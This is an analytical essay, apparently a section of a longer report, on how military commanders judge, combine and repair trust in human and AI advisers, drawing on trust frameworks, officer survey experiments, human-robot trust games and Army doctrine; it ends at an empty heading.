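An intelligent enemy is a better reason to judge a system by its weakest characteristic. Once an opponent is exploiting one weakness, the system's performance elsewhere matters very little. NIST, the American standards institute, describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". In the same passage, NIST accepts that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting, which a plain minimum can't reflect. Setting a separate pass mark for each characteristic would account for both points, and NIST leaves the thresholds to human judgement.

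Multiplying ratings can also rank advisers differently depending on the scale. Surveys usually ask for ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose one adviser gets a 5 and a 1 on two qualities, and another gets a 2 and a 2. The products are 5 and 4, so the first adviser ranks higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same ratings become 1 and 0 for the first adviser and 0.25 and 0.25 for the second. The first adviser's product is now zero, so the second ranks higher. A product is meaningful only if zero on the scale means a complete absence of the quality, whereas the average and the minimum give the same ranking on either scale.

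### Five trust points that multiply

In the RUSI paper, Balis and O'Neill propose a product for military AI. They name five "trust points" where the right amount of trust is crucial.

Deployment trust is trust in the decision to use AI for a job at all. Society, the organisation and the individual user all have to trust that decision, and in a coalition, allies with different views may have to as well. Google's employees withheld this trust in 2018, when they forced the company to withdraw from a military contract.

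Data trust is trust in the system's inputs. Armed forces often classify and store their data inconsistently, and an enemy will try to plant false data. Process trust is trust in how the system turns the data into an answer, and in the people who supply its data and work alongside it.

Output trust is trust in the answer itself. It is easiest to establish for things that staff can check, like the location of their own units, and hardest for the enemy's intentions. The commander can also be the problem. Balis and O'Neill use the term "decision-based evidence making" to describe commanders asking for fresh intelligence when the first batch contradicts them.

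Organisational trust is trust that the headquarters around the system has the structure and checks to use the system's output. Officers consider it the hardest kind of trust to get and arguably the most critical.

The five points of trust are "multiplicative", so if trust at one point is zero, overall trust is zero. This is persuasive for data, because even excellent software is no use to a brigade if the enemy fabricated its inputs. It is less persuasive for the organisation, since a badly run headquarters may waste a good recommendation without making it wrong.

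Balis and O'Neill assign no numbers to their framework. They based it on published research and interviews, and did not measure how trust at one point affects trust at another. They require only that overall trust stay positive, which for a product of scores between 0 and 1 means that no score is zero. Using the lowest score instead of the product would pass and fail the same systems. Their argument therefore supports letting a zero at any point veto a system, but gives no reason to multiply the scores rather than take the lowest.

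As AI gets harder to explain, they also want armed forces to rely less on process trust and strengthen the other points instead. Multiplying the scores allows this. Five scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.33, and if process trust then falls to 0.4, each of the other four has to rise to 0.95 to restore that figure. If overall trust is instead the lowest of the five scores, raising the other four would not help.

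### Perry's weights for language models

Perry instead gives every quality a weight. He observes that frameworks for trust between people measure integrity, intent, capability and results, and he wants officers to judge a language model much as they would a junior lieutenant. His framework has three pillars: character (ethics, fairness and safety), competence (truthfulness, robustness and privacy) and control (transparency and accountability). He lists 22 measures under these pillars, with weights from 0.8 to 1.5.

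| Pillar | Component | Measures and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Machine ethics | Explicit ethical reasoning 1.4; clear moral cases 1.3; social norms 1.2; ambiguous moral cases 1.1; emotional awareness 1.0 |
| Character | Fairness | Stereotypes 1.2; disparagement 1.2; preference 1.1 |
| Character | Safety | Resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round safeguards) 1.2; misuse 1.1; exaggerated safety 1.1; toxicity 1.0 |
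| Competence | Truthfulness | Internal knowledge 1.5; accuracy when a prompt contains falsehoods 1.5; external knowledge 1.4; hallucination 1.4; sycophancy 1.1 |
| Competence | Robustness | Unfamiliar kinds of data 1.4; typing errors and other noise 1.3 |
| Competence | Privacy | 0.8 |
| Control | Transparency | 1.3 |
| Control | Accountability | 1.3 |

The weights are Perry's judgement of what matters in war. He ranks privacy last because military networks are already secure and classified. He is wary of civilian safety filters because a bomb-disposal team has to be able to ask about explosives. These arguments are sensible, but he doesn't derive the weights from them, and another officer could easily defend different weights.

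For the assessment, Perry used existing results from TrustLLM instead of running his own tests. TrustLLM is a set of benchmarks that, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), covers six dimensions of trustworthiness with over 30 datasets and 16 models. Perry compared 13 models by their rank on each measure. He had wanted to multiply raw scores by the weights and add them up, but he judged this impractical because the tests use such different scales. He therefore gave no model a total score and formed an overall view by looking at which models ranked well on the heavily weighted measures.

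Models from OpenAI and Meta ranked highest. ChatGPT was weak on implicit ethics, which is judging the moral situations it is shown. GPT-4 was weak on external knowledge and on explicit ethics, which is reasoning about what to do in those situations. Meta's models had trouble with explicit ethics, hallucination and recognising unfamiliar data. Mistral's had the second-best internal knowledge but did poorly on nearly everything else. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is of little use to anyone choosing software in late 2026. It also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough, or how far ahead of the second it was.

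Perry couldn't rank anything on control, one of his three pillars, because TrustLLM has no data on it. His evidence for that pillar therefore comes from interviews and exercises. Until someone develops measures, he suggests that commanders ask whether they can understand why the model recommended a course of action and whether they can trace its output to particular inputs.

If someone applied Perry's weights, which add up to 26.9, character would account for 52 per cent of the total, competence for 39 and control for 10, mostly because character has twelve measures and control has two. Perry probably didn't intend this, since he gives the two heaviest weights to measures of competence. A model with no internal knowledge and perfect marks on everything else would score 94 per cent, yet Perry writes that a model that can't keep its facts straight should be grounded, and that some flaws are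 unacceptable. His text treats such flaws as vetoes, but his table averages them with everything else, so the two give opposite answers on the most important measures.

Perry also notes that trust depends on the setting, regardless of the scores. For example, he trusts his dog not to take food off the table when he is in the room, but trusts it less when he isn't.

### What officers do in an experiment

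Balis and O'Neill, like Perry, say how people ought to combine their judgements. The most useful evidence of how officers actually do it comes from Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with officers attending that college and the Naval War College. They were mostly experienced officers aged 36 to 55, and the services will choose future generals and admirals from among them.

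In a conjoint experiment, people rate hypothetical packages whose features a computer picks at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can compare the average rating of packages with, say, high precision to that of packages with low precision, and attribute the difference to precision. This works better than asking officers directly how much they care about civilian casualties, which encourages them to give the respectable answer.

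Each officer read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features of the technology varied:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- precision
- autonomy, from manual through shared control to full
- civilian deaths
- soldiers' lives saved
- contribution to the mission
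- regulation (none, American or international)
- which other country also used the technology

Officers rated nine such packages from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale is 0.25 and the midpoint is 0.5. In a 2024 essay for the Modern War Institute, he reported that nearly 100 officers gave over 800 ratings.

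A feature's marginal mean is the average rating of all packages with that feature. Maximum precision had a marginal mean of 0.70 and moderate precision 0.59, so going from moderate to maximum raised trust by 0.11. Researchers call that change the average marginal component effect.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level against 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum against moderate | +0.11 |
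| Autonomy | Full against shared control | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International against none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection against strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to mission | High against medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other users | Adversaries, allies or partners | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, more than a full step on the five-point scale. Most other variables had effects of less than half a step. Saving soldiers' lives also mattered, but less than civilian deaths. The size of an effect depends on how far apart the levels are, so these results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. The casualty figures apparently ran into the thousands, since one officer objected to a system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save two soldiers or fewer.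 If the range had stopped at 20 deaths, the effect would probably have been smaller.

International and American regulation both helped, with marginal means of 0.67 and 0.66, a difference well within chance. Officers seem to have disliked having no regulation.

Lushenko checked consistency by showing officers the same scenario before and after the nine ratings, and they gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time. He admits that some packages were odd, such as a communications relay that kills civilians, that the survey measured opinion at only one moment, and that filling in a form doesn't reproduce the exhaustion and anxiety of a crisis. The essay, which Brookings republished, calls the officers a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy.

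The bigger problem is that the 2026 article presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic-level decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, but the scenario describes a technology that Army forces use in a war already under way. The 2024 essay presents the same survey as being about the battlefield. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level, and invites anyone who disagrees to rerun the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, it is safer to read the figures as attitudes to a new piece of equipment, because officers may well want other things from software that advises on whether to escalate.

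### Approving what they do not trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another experiment from that month at the same two colleges, which asked officers about trust and support separately. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four described AI that made tactical or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight, and the fifth, the baseline, left out both the level of decision and the type of oversight. Trust was lowest when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 per cent below the baseline. It was 10.5 per cent below the baseline when humans oversaw strategic decisions.

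Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than any of the other three kinds, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this kind "minotaur warfare" because the machine is the head and the soldiers are the body. He suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a form of warfare they don't like because their services' plans for future war are based on it.

The gap between support and trust may instead reflect sound judgement. Whether the armed forces should have a system depends on the alternatives. An officer who expects the enemy's machines to find and hit targets in seconds might sensibly support a system that is only moderately reliable, because the human process it replaces would lose. People may also just give higher marks when asked about support than about trust, but then the gap should have been similar for all four kinds of warfare, and it was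 mostly confined to this one.

In either case, a rule that turns four scores into a level of trust doesn't by itself determine a decision. In the 1995 model, trust must still exceed the perceived risk, and these officers seem to have weighed the risk of going without the machine as well. A questionnaire about trust may therefore not show whether officers would use the machine. Kahn and colleagues avoided this problem at West Point by measuring what cadets did with advice.

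### Which rule fits the data

The main results of the conjoint experiment can't show by themselves whether officers add the features together, multiply them or go by the worst one, because each effect is an average over all the other features. The rules differ only in how features combine. If officers add, a fault lowers trust by the same amount whatever else is in the package. If they multiply, a fault lowers trust less in a package that is already poor, because there is less trust left to lose. If they go by the worst feature, a fault lowers trust only if it is the worst one.

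Lushenko reports one combination of variables in enough detail to check. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 overall, but by 0.12 when the machine was carrying out strikes. Strikes were already rated lower than intelligence collection, so if officers multiplied the variables, autonomy should have lowered trust less for strikes. The difference between the two estimates may be chance. But it fits better with officers adding up pros and cons, and caring more about human control when the machine can kill, than with officers multiplying the variables or going by the lowest one.

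Officers gave civilian deaths a heavy weight but did not treat them as a veto. Packages with the most civilian deaths still had an average rating of 0.47, just under the midpoint, whereas a veto would have pushed it close to zero. Officers did mark a system down once it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. But a weighted average would produce the same result, because a gain of 0.05 for mission success can't make up for a loss of 0.31.

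That average may hide vetoes by individual officers. The figures imply a rating of about 0.78 for packages with almost no civilian deaths. A fall to 0.47 could mean that every officer's trust dropped by 0.31, or that trust dropped to zero for 40 per cent of officers and stayed the same for the rest. Some of their written comments do suggest cut-offs. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable, and another wanted at least a medium contribution to the mission. But another was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which is a trade-off.

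Younger people seem more willing to accept trade-offs among the variables. Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps in November 2023, and they were more willing than the senior officers to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

On balance, the data suggest that officers take a weighted average, with very unequal weights that change with the task, and that some officers probably also apply cut-offs. They don't support the idea that officers multiply the variables. But this is weak evidence about the four trustee variables. Precision is a fair stand-in for ability, and contribution to the mission for results, but the experiment didn't vary an adviser's honesty or motives.

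A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Officers would choose between B and each of four versions of A, with the score of 0.2 on a different variable in each version. An officer who averages will prefer B to a version of A only if the low-scoring variable carries more than two-sevenths of the total weight. Four weights that add up to 1 can't all be larger than two-sevenths, so an officer who chose B all four times could not be using a weighted average, whatever the weights. That officer would have to be multiplying the scores, judging by the lowest one or applying a cut-off.

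## How trust changes after a failure

A commander revises an adviser's scores after each outcome. Suppose the brigade strikes the two-storey building on the intelligence officer's advice, and families were living in it. In the 1995 model, a feedback loop leads the commander to revise one or more beliefs about the officer, which changes how much the commander trusts the next recommendation. In the four-variable scheme, the officer's results also get worse, whatever caused the mistake.

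The loop also stops if trust drops below the perceived risk, because the commander no longer acts on the officer's advice and the officer produces no new results that could restore trust. Too little trust can therefore last indefinitely unless somebody checks how the rejected advice would have turned out, whereas bad strikes tend to reveal too much trust.

### Could not, would not, or broke a rule

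The harm is the same whether the officer misread the rooftop antenna, argued a weak case to win credit, or broke staff rules by hiding the age of the image. But what to expect from the next recommendation depends on which explanation is true.

One concealment can reduce trust more than one mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before the strike, the commander sees a 10 per cent chance that the officer is a poor analyst and a separate 10 per cent chance that the officer is dishonest. Good analysts misread such an image 10 per cent of the time and poor ones 30 per cent, so a misreading is three times as likely from a poor analyst. Honest officers conceal a problem 1 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 30 per cent, so a concealment is 30 times as likely from a dishonest officer. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios, following Bayes' rule, raises the chance of a poor analyst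 from 10 to 25 per cent after a misreading, and the chance of a dishonest officer from 10 to 77 per cent after a concealment.

Trust also recovers more slowly after dishonesty than after error. Five correct readings in a row would bring the chance that an analyst is poor back below 10 per cent, but it would take ten honest reports to bring the chance that an officer is dishonest back below that level. Ten is optimistic, because a dishonest officer under suspicion will take care to be honest for a while.

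### A trust game with a human or a robot

In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, including researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used a game to try to separate these kinds of failure. They recruited 44 adults through a university and online advertisements. Each played a banker with $50 of real money, who could lend between $1 and $13 a round to a "runner". The runner then had two minutes to collect boxes in a virtual maze, and sent back a share of the earnings. Some participants had a human runner, who went to another room. Others had a NAO, a small humanoid robot that sat on a desk near them. The researchers had recorded every run in advance.

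In rounds three and four of five, the runner let the banker down. In the ability version, it ran into buildings and searched places that had no boxes. In the benevolence version, it collected mostly red boxes, whose earnings only the runner could keep. In the integrity version, it collected boxes as effectively as before but sent back less than it had promised, for no visible reason. The banker got the same amount back in each version, so any difference in trust came from the apparent cause of the loss and not its size. The runner behaved well again in round five.

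After every round, participants rated the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 on a 17-item questionnaire. The size of each loan measured their behaviour. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which is the variation an effect explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Effect | Ability rating | Benevolence rating | Integrity rating | Money lent |
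|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.41* | 0.45* | 0.53* | 0.38* |
| Kind of violation | 0.20* | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human or robot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Round × kind of violation | 0.17* | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Round × human or robot | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12* |
| Kind of violation × human or robot | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

*Statistically significant.

The top row shows that trust fell sharply after the violations. Ratings rose again after the good fifth round, though benevolence and integrity did not return to their initial levels. Lending could not recover because participants made their last loan before they saw the runner behave well.

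The kind of failure mattered less than the invented example would suggest. Clumsy runs damaged ability ratings most, but benevolence and integrity ratings fell about equally whatever the runner had done wrong. People who watched a clumsy runner also thought less of its honesty. Perhaps they did not sort blame as carefully as the 1995 model requires. Alternatively, clumsiness may have been easier to notice, because participants saw it directly but had to infer a motive from box colours or a short payment.

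Ratings were almost the same whether the runner was human or a robot, but after the violations people lent more to the robot. Alarcon and colleagues had predicted the opposite for ability and integrity failures. Poor performance also seemed to hurt the robot's integrity rating more, while a broken promise seemed to hurt the human's more, though this result fell just short of significance. That pattern would make sense if people think only humans can betray them. But the statistics imply that the analysis used 42 people, about seven in each of six groups, and Alarcon and colleagues call the sample underpowered, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

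### The laboratory's 2021 report on bias against robots

*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) reports on a larger programme, with 953 people online and 204 in person. They played versions of the same game, starting with $25 online or $50 in person, and the runner returned only half of the loan in the bad rounds. The measures were again the amount of money lent and ratings of trustworthiness. The report states which differences were significant but gives no effect sizes.

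The programme began with a runner who simply broke promises, and people reacted the same way whether the runner was a human or a robot. A later online study, which used only human runners, confirmed that failures of ability damaged trust more than failures of benevolence or integrity. The latter two had similar effects.

An in-person study compared humans and robots on all three kinds of failure. The robot's overall trustworthiness rating fell more than the human's after ability and benevolence failures, but not after integrity failures. Alarcon's explanation is that people's beliefs about machines need some information to work on, and a short payment without a reason gives them none. Lending fell by similar amounts for humans and robots. (The report later concludes that ability failures had the strongest effect on lending in this study, which is hard to square with its own statement that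 lending didn't differ between conditions.)

The last study was again run online, but this time people lost more trust in the human partner than in the robot. It also tested the perfect automation schema and found that people inclined to all-or-nothing thinking judged a failing robot to be less benevolent than other people did. The report's summary claim that people are biased against robot partners fits the in-person study but not the online one.

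In both the report and the 44-person experiment, every kind of failure lowered trust, ability failures lowered ability ratings most, and people didn't punish a robot more than a human when deciding how much to lend. The results on ratings differed. The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same laboratory ran the same game, and some of the 44 participants may well be among the report's 204. Gibson and colleagues' experiment with students also came from this programme.

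### Whether machines lose more trust for the same fault

Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, again found differences between human and robot partners on all three ratings but none in behaviour. TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, ran a more independent test with a co-author from the US Army's research laboratory. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) objected that selfishness is an odd fault to give a robot, because robots have no use for money. Participants followed a virtual human or robot through a simulated military mission while it warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

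| Experiment | Ratings after the failure | Money lent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarcon and colleagues, 44 people | No clear difference | More to the robot |
| Alarcon, broken promises only | No difference | No difference |
| Alarcon, in person | Robot lost more, except after integrity failures | No difference |
| Alarcon, online | Human lost more | – |
| Alarcon and colleagues, 2023 | Differences on all three | No difference |
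| Kox and colleagues, 2025 | No difference | – |

There is no good evidence that machines generally lose more trust than people for the same fault. People sometimes rate machines worse, but their decisions with money don't show the same difference.

Machines arguably *should* lose more trust than people do after a mistake. If an officer misreads an image because of tiredness, the mistake is weak evidence about other officers. A software fault is in every copy of that version, and a similar image will probably produce the same mistake until someone changes the program. One bad recommendation may therefore justify doubts in every headquarters that runs the software. On the other hand, engineers can often reproduce a software failure and test a fix, which nobody can do with an officer's motives.

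The TNO experiment shows more clearly than the trust game why the cause of a failure matters. Explaining an error repaired perceptions of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice repaired only perceptions of its ability. This is reasonable because a partner that knowingly put speed ahead of someone's safety will presumably do so again. The explanation was still useful as a warning about the partner's priorities.

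### Pilots as parents

Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots who, unlike the participants in these experiments, expected to do something like training their machine teammate. The pilots saw themselves as its parents while it developed. While it was still learning, they would feel responsible for its behaviour and might keep trusting it even after it had acted unethically. That would end once they felt it had matured. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had processed the situation, though they worried that they wouldn't be able to. They would also expect some sign that it was improving or planned to improve.

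In the 1995 model, context can clear a trustee of blame, and these pilots excuse a machine's failures because it is immature. This attitude is sensible on a training range, where pilots' corrections shape the system. It is riskier in a squadron that receives finished software from a contractor, because the pilots may feel like parents but be unable to teach the machine anything. The pilots also rely on their own feelings to judge when the machine has matured, so a supplier who describes every release as an early version could delay that judgment for years. A written standard, such as a set number of clean trials, would be a better way to decide. The evidence comes from fourteen pilots talking about teammates they mostly had to imagine, so it can't show how common this attitude is or whether it would survive a real death.

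### What repairs trust in a machine

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that it won't happen again, and a request for forgiveness. An officer's regret is evidence of character, because admitting a mistake to the commander can damage the officer's career. A machine has no career at risk, and its designers can make it apologise whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, so the word "sorry" should not change how much a commander trusts the machine.

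Kox and colleagues tested whether a drone's apology helps restore trust, using videos of two house searches shown to 64 civilians and 65 military participants. A small drone scouted ahead and advised them to proceed normally or with care, and halfway through each search its advice was wrong. For about half of each group, the drone then expressed regret and explained the error. For the rest, it made no comment. The apology significantly improved the recovery of trust among the civilians, but not among the military participants. The groups were tested in separate studies, and a significant result in only one doesn't prove that they differ. Still, testing only civilians could have led to recommending apologies for military drones without evidence that soldiers respond to them.

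Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated how certain it was, and this also reduced the loss of trust among civilians after its wrong advice. Stating certainty is an attractive precaution if the stated level is accurate, but the 90 per cent confidence of the Air Force's target-recognition program was not.

Chatbots readily apologise for their mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from language models, and found that users broadly preferred explanations. They disagreed about which type suited a hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. The study had no condition without an apology, so it can't show that any of the apologies repaired trust. A language model's promise to do better means little, because a conversation does not normally alter the underlying model. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of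 human-AI teaming, recommends making a machine's reasoning and corrections visible, and avoiding social cues that raise expectations and deepen the disappointment when it errs.

Explanations are more useful than regret because people can check them. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people fought fires in a computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot would not come when called because it was helping someone evacuate the building, out of the player's sight. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10.

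| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did not reduce the first drop in trust, but by the end trust had almost fully recovered. A longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that explanations help. Scores fell by nearly the same amount without a reason (6.35 points) as with one (5.79), although Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant. The curt message may also have annoyed players, in which case the game partly measured their reaction to its tone.

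An explanation can repair trust even if it is wrong. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot repaired trust best when it blamed external factors and worst when it admitted an integrity failure. A supplier that wants to keep its contract has an obvious reason to blame external factors such as the weather, so a commander should want to see the system's logs as well as its explanation.

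The most sensible way for a machine to repair trust is to correct its fault. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them by freezing, misplacing a piece or failing to grip one. Participants rated a robot that acknowledged its failures higher than one that carried on without comment. In the fullest acknowledgement, the robot named the fault, apologised and, if it had misplaced or dropped the piece, corrected the mistake. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the words. Even a vague admission that something might have gone wrong improved the ratings.

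People lost less trust in the robot when it made the same mistake three times than when it made three different ones. A commander could reasonably react similarly, because a staff can work around a known fault, whereas three unrelated faults suggest more to come. But a recurring fault also shows that nobody has fixed it, and an enemy can learn it too. Promising a fix too early is risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and others in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no comment.

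To show that they have corrected targeting software, engineers have to rerun the case that failed and then try new cases of the same kind. A successful rerun shows only that the program now handles that one image. By the rule of three, a short run of new cases without errors can't rule out a substantial error rate. The engineers also need to check that the change hasn't broken something else.

A commander can also keep the system but change its role, perhaps by letting it rule out buildings as command posts but no longer nominate them. This lowers the risk of acting on its advice, so the change can work even if trust never recovers. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* offers some support for this approach. It describes focus groups with people whose simulated machine teammate had behaved unethically. The teammate's apologies and denials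 did not repair their trust, but they could still trust it to perform tasks. Demoting software is also easier than demoting an officer, who may resent it.

### From games to combat

The trust games are decent evidence that failure lowers trust and that the apparent cause of the failure can matter. The size of the drop and the speed of recovery will probably be different in military operations. Bankers in the game saw each result within minutes, knew who had let them down and stood to lose a few dollars. After a strike, the damage report may come late, several people may share the blame, and somebody's family may have been killed.

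In a more realistic study, *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with a human or robot adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians'. After hearing their adviser's recommendation, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. This fits the finding that people behave much the same towards human and robot partners, but the study did not test how cadets respond after an adviser fails them.

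Most of these experiments also count a repair as successful if trust goes back up, whether or not that trust is justified. It was justified in the firefighting game, because the robot had a good reason to refuse. The scouting drone was no more reliable after apologising than before, so the soldiers who were unmoved by the apology may have judged the drone more accurately than the civilians who forgave it.

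Soldiers also often can't stop using a system they no longer trust. A banker in the game who had lost faith in the runner could cut the loan to a dollar, but a brigade that gets its whole picture of the battlefield from one network will go on using it after a failure. The lost trust will show up as extra checks, slower approvals and staff officers keeping paper maps again. A researcher who recorded only whether the brigade still used the network would wrongly conclude that trust had survived.

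## Prudent trust compared with no trust and absolute trust

A brigade that starts double-checking its network after a failure may be acting sensibly or wasting its staff's time. It depends on how often the network is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how long a check takes and how many mistakes the check would find.

Absolute trust is trust that no evidence of error would reduce. A commander with no trust in a person or machine refuses to depend on it, however well it performs. "Prudent trust" has no standard definition, but the contrast with these extremes makes its meaning clear enough. A commander with prudent trust relies on a person or machine for a particular task, has evidence for doing so, checks more carefully when more is at stake, and would trust it more or less if the evidence changed.

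Under Bayes' rule, commanders who start with no trust or absolute trust in a system may happen to be right, but if they are wrong, no evidence can correct them. Suppose a commander is 99 per cent sure that a targeting system is sound, and the system then makes an error that is thirty times as likely from an unsound system. The odds that it is sound fall from 99:1 to 99:30, a probability of 77 per cent. A commander who was 100 per cent sure stays 100 per cent sure, because infinite odds divided by thirty are still infinite. A commander who starts at 0 per cent likewise stays there after any number of successes.

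### Calibrated trust, smart trust and prudent risk

Lee and See, who adapted the 1995 model to automation, wanted operators' trust to match what the automation can do. Duenser and Douglas describe this calibrated trust as accurately reflecting the technology's trustworthiness. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, so that an operator might trust one function of a system but not another, or stop trusting it when conditions change. Prudent trust is similar, but it must match the evidence the commander has rather than the system's real performance, which nobody knows at the time.

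Suppose a system that is right 90 per cent of the time happens to complete thirty exercises without a failure. A commander who estimates its accuracy at 97 per cent from this record is prudent but badly calibrated. Another commander, who guesses 90 per cent because the supplier's salesman seemed nervous, is well calibrated but not prudent. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) calls trust warranted when the trustee's trustworthiness causes it. By that definition, the second commander's trust is unwarranted, because the salesman's nervousness had nothing to do with the software.

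Calibration also doesn't account for the stakes of a decision. A commander who knows that a system is right nine times in ten still has to decide whether that is good enough for striking the two-storey building. Tudorache (2025), in *Increasing Trust in Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Contexts*, argues that armed forces should calibrate trust through training, transparency, human-machine teaming and data governance. Most of these measures would improve the commander's estimate of the system's reliability, and better data might also improve the system, but the commander would still have to decide how reliable it must be to justify a strike.

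Covey recommends "smart trust", which combines a high propensity to trust with careful analysis of the opportunity, the risk and the other person's credibility. He calls a high propensity without the analysis blind trust, and analysis without the propensity suspicion. Smart trust comes close to prudent trust but favours people who are inclined to trust. A sceptical officer who studied a bad system and rejected it would count as suspicious, despite having done everything prudence requires. Covey wrote mainly for business, where starting with goodwill often speeds things up, but in war that goodwill also helps an enemy who plants false data.

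Ronald Reagan made the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" famous during arms-control talks with the Soviet Union, and Perry took it as the title of his paper on language models. In arms control the emphasis was on "verify", because the two sides didn't trust each other. As advice to a commander, the proverb leaves open how much to verify, and verifying everything can take more effort than it saves. The title of the Modern War Institute's *Trust the AI but Keep Your Powder Dry* adapts an older saying about trusting in God. Keeping powder dry is a useful addition, because a commander also needs a way to carry on if the trust is misplaced.

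The US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) describes a related idea, prudent risk, which means deliberately accepting possible injury or loss because the commander judges the outcome worth the risk. It distinguishes this from gambling, which means staking a whole action on a single event without considering the danger to the force if that event does not go as expected. The manual also tells commanders not to delay while they wait for perfect intelligence. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* also includes "accept prudent risk" among its principles, while the Army's 2019 manual, *ADP 6-0*, calls the principle "risk acceptance".

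Prudent trust differs from prudent risk in that it concerns the source of advice rather than an action. A commander can take a prudent risk on the word of a known liar, for example by sending a cheap drone to look at a place the liar named. The Army's description of gambling does fit absolute trust well, though. A commander who stakes an operation on one system's output, with no plan in case it is wrong, is gambling even if the system is usually right.

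*Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, proposes defining trust as "assured reliance" supported by clear claims, evidence and accountability. The accountability requirement goes beyond prudent trust, because a commander can have good evidence for trusting a system whose maker is accountable to nobody.

### What the extremes cost with subordinates

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought commanders gain very little by constantly intervening. In a passage reprinted in *ADP 6-0*, he argues that a commander who does this takes over other people's work, destroys their effectiveness, and ends up with more tasks than anyone could finish. Simple arithmetic supports the point about workload. If ten subordinates each bring the commander twelve decisions a day, and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews alone take ten hours a day.

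Distrust can also make subordinates worse at their jobs. According to the U.S. Army manual of 2012, subordinates are more willing to use their initiative when they believe their commander trusts them, and they gain less experience when the commander makes every decision. A commander who wrongly thinks the platoon leaders are incapable and makes their decisions for a year may therefore make them incapable. The manual also warns that too much punishment produces a "zero-defects" climate. Officers in such a climate take less initiative and have good reason to hide their mistakes, which leaves the commander with less evidence of their ability.

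Absolute trust saves the ten hours at first. But Army commanders can delegate their authority and not their responsibility, so they still answer for mistakes they never looked for. The 2012 manual associates excessive leniency with lower standards and a lack of confidence on all sides. Absolute trust also deprives good officers of recognition, because their commander would trust anybody.

The manuals recommend a middle course. Commanders should "supervise just enough" to assure their subordinates' success and should let them learn from mistakes, but shouldn't keep excusing errors that show a serious lack of judgement. In large battles, units may suddenly have to work with strangers. The 2019 manual tells commanders to assume that new teams have a basic level of competence, because they have had common training, until events prove otherwise. This trust rests on evidence and can be revised,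 though the evidence is about the training system and not the particular people.

### What the extremes cost with machines

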